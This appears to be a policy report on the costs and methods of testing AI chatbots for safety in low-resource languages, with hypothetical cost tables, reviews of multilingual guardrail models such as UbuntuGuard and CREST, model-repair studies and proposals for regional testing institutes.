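Running the model is the cheap part of testing it. Kanepajs and colleagues paid about half a cent per answer in 2024, and the cost was similar for an older project, HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford University. Dias reports HELM's costs in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI. The project involved putting about 17.4 million questions to 30 models, which took $38,001 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours on specialised chips for the rest. Assuming the chips cost $2 an hour, the total was about $77,000, or 0.4 cents per question.

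Human work costs far more. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted an American test of bias. Before they could test a model, they removed or rewrote questions that didn't fit India, hired annotators to check the rest, translated everything into seven languages, had people check the translations, and devised new ways to score the answers.

The next two tables cover a hypothetical company that tests one language with 500 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 500 medical questions, and releases four versions of its model a year. Everyone who writes, checks or grades earns $30 an hour. All the figures in the first table are assumptions except the half-cent fee.

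| Item | Working | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check 1,500 prompts | 20 minutes each | $15,000 |
| Replace a fifth of the prompts for each of the three later versions | 900 prompts, 20 minutes each | $9,000 |
| Grade the answers of four versions | Three graders, 4 minutes per answer | $36,000 |
| Bilingual doctor, statistician and manager | $15,000 per version | $60,000 |
| Fees for running the models | Half a cent per answer | $30 |
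| Total | | $120,030 |

To estimate what the company would earn, suppose that 4% of a language's speakers use the chatbot in that language, that 1% of those users pay $50 a year, and that half of this revenue goes on running costs. The $50 price is close to the 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month that OpenAI charged for a cheap plan it launched in India in August 2025. The first test delays the launch by a month, but later tests don't reduce sales because the old version stays available.

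| | Large language (50 million speakers) | Tigrinya (9 million speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000,000 | 360,000 |
| Paying users | 20,000 | 3,600 |
| Yearly sales | $1,000,000 | $180,000 |
| Left after running costs | $500,000 | $90,000 |
| Lost to a month's delay | $41,700 | $7,500 |
| Testing | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| First-year result | $338,300 profit | $37,500 loss |

On these assumptions, a company earns about one cent a year per speaker before the cost of testing, and needs about 13 million speakers to break even in the first year, so it would test the large language and drop Tigrinya.

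The result depends heavily on the share of users who pay. If it were 2%, a company would make a profit of $45,000 from Tigrinya. But few people in Eritrea have internet access, and running costs per answer can be several times higher than in English, so the true figure is probably worse than the one in the table.

Large developers could easily absorb a loss of $37,500, and many already give their products away to win users. Still, some drug companies kept medicines out of Japan, a far richer market, to avoid running another clinical trial.

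The decision to test also depends on what the company would lose by failing. Suppose it earns $2 million a year in Ethiopia, mostly from people who write in Amharic or English. If failing in Tigrinya would bar it from the country, a $120,000 Tigrinya test is a good investment. If it would lose only its Tigrinya users, switching Tigrinya off is cheaper. A rule that lets other users keep access is fairer, but it gives the company less reason to test.

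The threat of a country-wide ban fails if meeting the government's demands would cost the company more than it earns there. Tests in 20 languages would cost $2.4 million, more than the company earns in Ethiopia. India could demand more because, according to Dias, it accounts for about 16% of ChatGPT's visitors, second only to the United States. Testing one chatbot in all 22 of India's listed languages would cost $2.6 million a year, which OpenAI would surely pay to stay.

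### Small firms and untested models

A bill of $120,000 is trivial for OpenAI but would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $480,000. Indian start-ups complained of a similar burden from the 2024 permission rule. A local firm may need to cover only one or two languages and can often hire native speakers more cheaply. But if it builds on another company's model, it has to retest whenever that company changes the model.

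A government could exempt small firms, but their users would then lose the protection. Those users may need it more than most, because local firms often build on small open-weight models with weaker safeguards.

The worry about people moving to open-weight models has some support. *DeepSEA* (2026) compared Google's Gemini-3-Flash with Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from the same company, in 12 Southeast Asian languages. Gemini scored above 92% in mathematics in every language. Gemma did well in the best-resourced languages but scored 68.8% in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines. The test measured ability, not safety, but an Ilocano speaker who had to switch from Gemini to Gemma would probably get worse answers.

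Nobody has measured how many people would switch. Few people can run a model of Gemma's size at home, so most would use one through another company's website or app. A government that knew about that company could apply the same test to it.

### Sharing the cost

Several companies can use the same prompts. *Lost in Localization* (2025) presents RabakBench, a test set for Singapore's languages, and uses it to compare 13 safety filters, including commercial ones from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Dias describes how Tattle, an Indian civil society organisation, worked with social workers, journalists and other native speakers to produce 1,001 Hindi prompts about hate speech and sex crimes.

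In the hypothetical case, free prompts would save the company $24,000, which isn't enough to make Tigrinya worth serving. Almost all of the other $96,000 pays for grading and supervising the tests of each version. If the rule also required a full test for only two of the four versions, the cost would fall to $48,000 and the company would make a profit of $34,500, but an untested version might be worse than the one before it.

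Mistakes in a shared test set also affect everyone who uses it. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), leading models solved a test almost perfectly in English, but GPT-5 appeared to do 17.6% worse in French. The paper attributes distortions in such results to translation errors and scoring details. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) likewise found severe mistranslations behind some of its most extreme results. A company could stop supporting a language because of a fault in the test, so it is worth paying native speakers to check the prompts.

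Countries could also accept each other's results, as India may now do for some drugs. One Swahili test could then serve Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. The testing country would have to name the exact model version and publish the raw counts, because the other countries may set different limits. But this only helps once some country has paid for the first test.

Public money could pay for the testing, but the countries with the most under-tested languages have the least to spend. Dias puts initial public funding for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, against $65 million for the British AI safety institute and $82 million for the American one. At $120,000 per language, India's $2 million would test one chatbot in 16 languages for a year. Indian graders would probably cost less than $30 an hour, so the money would pay for more testing. The United Nations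 is also setting up a Global Fund for AI, and Dias wants it to support testing as well as computing power and skills.

Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in an article for the think tank CEPA that markets are unlikely to close the language gap. He considers it unrealistic to invest heavily in thousands of languages, and wants governments to favour languages where money would help the most people. Tigrinya might lose out under that rule too. His suggestion of using public purchasing to make developers invest in small languages suits them better. A health ministry that spent $100,000 a year on a Tigrinya service would more than cover the loss in the example, and could refuse to sign without good test results.

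#### A regional institute

Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build its own institute for testing advanced AI. Her proposed institute would work through the African Union, pool scarce experts, and build on the Union's data policy framework and AI strategy. She also wants civil society groups to take part, because they often see harm before it reaches official reports.

She doesn't say what the institute would cost. On the assumptions above, testing five chatbots in 20 languages would cost $12 million a year, less than a fifth of the British institute's budget. A permanent staff would probably do it for less, since the same doctors and statisticians could work on all five.

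The institute would also give African governments some protection from foreign pressure. Dias thinks such pressure, including the threat of tariffs, could deter poor countries from requiring tests, especially if they depend on aid. Threats would probably be less effective against a whole continent.

A new institute could test how a chatbot handles Hausa without special access, by using the public version like any other customer. It might not see models before release, since companies give existing institutes that access voluntarily and might not extend it to a new one. Results from the public version would come a few weeks after the launch, so they would suit a rule that removes functions from a product already on sale better than one that delays the launch.

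### What milder measures change

Companies are less likely to leave a country over a measure that costs them little, but only some such measures hinder people in other countries who want to misuse a system.

| Measure | What it changes | Does it hinder misuse from abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | What users expect | No |
| List of supported languages with results | What buyers and regulators know | Only if it leads to repairs |
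| Removing a function in one language | What the system will do | Yes, if it applies worldwide |
| Translation through English | The language the model works in | Depends on the model |
| Multilingual guardrail model | Which requests and answers get through | Yes, on services that use it |
| Repair inside the model | How often the model refuses | Yes |
| Staged release with monitoring | Who uses the system first | No, if the stages are countries |

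#### Labels and published results

Paying a person to translate a warning into Tigrinya once costs almost nothing, so no company would leave over it. It is unclear whether the warning protects anyone. India has relied on a duty to warn users since March 2024, but there is no known study of its effects. People who have no doctor to ask may believe the warning and use the chatbot anyway.

A list of supported languages with test results would be more useful to a hospital, which can compare products before buying. Song and colleagues want measurable thresholds for language support, so that a developer couldn't claim to support Lingala just because its chatbot replies in it.

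But published numbers can mislead. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five safety filters in 11 languages. They found that if a developer reports only false alarms, the language its filter handles worst can look like the one it treats most fairly. For example, a filter that never flags anything in Arabic raises no false alarms in that language.

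Chance inflates the measured gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. Suppose a system fails exactly 5% of the time in each of 11 languages, and the developer tests each language with 75 prompts. The best and worst results will still differ by about 8 percentage points on average. Readers therefore could not interpret a reported gap of 8 points unless the developer also published the number of prompts.

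#### Removing functions

Blocking a chatbot's medical advice in one language protects users more directly than a label does, and the company keeps most of its sales. But the software has to recognise a medical question in Tigrinya before it can decline to answer. It may fail to do so because it was trained on too little Tigrinya text, which is also why the chatbot gives bad advice.

A medical translation app avoids this problem because its developer can remove Tigrinya from the menu. For general chatbots, no known study has measured how reliably such a limit works in a low-resource language, or what people did instead.

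#### Translating through English

A chatbot can translate a question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compared this with answering directly, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Translation made answers more correct and more fluent in low-resource languages, but slightly worse in well-resourced ones.

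This could also make testing cheaper. A company that kept the same translator while it replaced the model behind it could test the translator thoroughly once and check later versions of the model mainly in English.

The translator's mistakes would remain, as in the insecticide case. English also isn't always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* covered 61 configurations of commercial models in 10 languages, and 22 of them were more vulnerable to harmful requests in English than in low-resource languages. For those 22, answering everything in English could increase misuse.

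### Multilingual guardrail models

A guardrail model that worked in every language would let a company add protection without retraining its chatbot. Researchers usually rate these filters by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

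A filter that is right 80% of the time when it flags something, but catches only 40% of harmful messages, scores 53.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a safety filter on only 13 languages and aimed to cover 100. They grouped the languages by how similarly an existing model represented them, and chose one or two from each group for training. They then tested the filter in 11 low-resource languages it hadn't been trained on. The larger version averaged 86.3 in English and 83.9 in Hausa. Its lowest score among the 11 was 82.6, in Icelandic.

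Training a filter on one language seems to help a great deal with related ones. In one experiment, a filter trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, while one trained on Assamese itself scored 84.7. If this held generally, developers wouldn't need a large training set for every language, which would lower the cost of serving small ones.

But the non-English training data and the test data for the 11 languages were machine-translated, so the scores mainly show that the filter works on translated English. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test set that reflects local norms, the larger version scored only 56.8. The smaller version, the only one the developers have released, scored 69.4. CREST also builds on a model whose 100 languages don't include Tigrinya.

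Other filters show the same weakness on more natural text. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 84 on parallel prompts in many languages but 52 on real toxic prompts. SingGuard is a competing filter, so its developers had a reason to choose tests it did well on.

#### Results in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrail models in 10 African languages. The test began with questions from 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned these into safety rules, and two other models wrote conversations that either followed or broke them. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into the African languages.

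This is the test set with the poorly translated Hausa rules. Before testing any filters, the researchers dropped every item that scored 70 or less for translation quality, which cut the Hausa set from 468 items to 278. The table shows the F1 scores of some of the filters.

| Guardrail model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
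| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Keeping the rules in English costs nothing and raised the largest model's score by nearly 30 points, but it made Qwen3Guard worse. The 20-billion-parameter model also beat the 120-billion one in all three settings. A company therefore can't tell from a filter's size or its English score how well it will work in Hausa. The filter needs its own local test, which adds to the cost it was supposed to reduce.

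A small, locally built filter can do better than a large general one. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a lightweight classifier for Singapore that beat the next-best system by 8–25% in Singlish (Singapore's local English), Chinese and Malay. But the seven systems in that comparison scored only between 30% and 70%. Sabadin and colleagues' five filters did worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 filter-language pairs. The more capable filters improved in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of that study's three authors work for Tuteliq, a company in this field.

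#### An English–Farsi test for asylum seekers

A guardrail model should also reach the same verdict whatever language its rules are in. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, tested this with 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered them, and three guardrail models judged every answer twice, once with rules in English and once with the same rules in Farsi.

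| Guardrail model | Share of answers with a substantially different verdict |
|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0–3.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10–21% |
| Glider | 36–53% |

The ranges cover the three chatbots. A different verdict means a switch between pass and fail for GPT-5-nano, and a change of at least two points on a five-point scale for the other two.

FlowJudge looks the most reliable, but that may be because it scored leniently. It gave the chatbot Mistral Small about 4.7 out of 5 for its Farsi answers, while a Farsi speaker gave them 3.55. One person did all the human grading, and only GPT-5-nano judged the answers more than once, so the exact rates could change if the study were repeated.

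The test also shows why a general safety policy isn't enough. Telling a political refugee to contact their country's embassy can put them in danger, even though the advice sounds harmless. A filter can't catch this mistake in any language unless it has a rule about it.

### Repairing the model itself

A filter protects only the services that use it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. A fix made to the model itself is harder to avoid, though further training can undo it.

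*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured the gap in three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in well-resourced languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Their internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in the low-resource languages, but the signal was often too weak to trigger a refusal. This is compatible with Oppong and colleagues' finding that little of the English signal survives in African languages, since a weak signal can still separate the two kinds of request.

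The researchers trained a simple classifier on this signal and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. When the classifier judged a request harmful, they strengthened the signal. The refusal rate rose to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Answers took at most 2.2% longer on average.

Sixty-four examples are few enough to collect in almost any language, but the repair closed only about half the gap. In Amharic, two of the three models still refused only about a third of harmful requests. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a government or local firm can't apply it to ChatGPT. OpenAI could, but nobody has shown that it works on a model that large.

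*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* describes another repair, which adjusted about 3% of a model's parameters and improved safety in all 10 languages the researchers tried, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. It also reports that factual corrections made in English often don't carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A developer that fixed a medical error in English would therefore have to check the same fact in each of the other languages.

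### Staged release with local monitoring

A company can offer a system to a few clinics before opening it to a whole country. Song and colleagues recommend building up safety work in stages, from recognising a script to following instructions and eventually full monitoring. A developer could release functions in the same order, with general conversation first and medical advice much later.

Some of the institutions for this exist. Kenya's Communications Authority has a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI products, though Orembo says the country still needs more technical capacity to evaluate imported systems. In Singapore, a 2025 pilot paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers. It found that the acceptable error rate depends heavily on the use, and is much lower for clinics than for customer service. Neither scheme is known to have measured whether staged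 release reduced harm in a low-resource language.

Monitoring can find errors that are too rare for a test to catch. If a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 conversations, reviewers need to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. A group of clinics with 100 conversations a day would take ten months to reach that number. Patients often wouldn't notice the mistake, so the clinics would need a bilingual doctor to check a large sample of the conversations.

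Patients in the first clinics bear the risk of whatever the tests missed, so the clinics should tell them and let them refuse.
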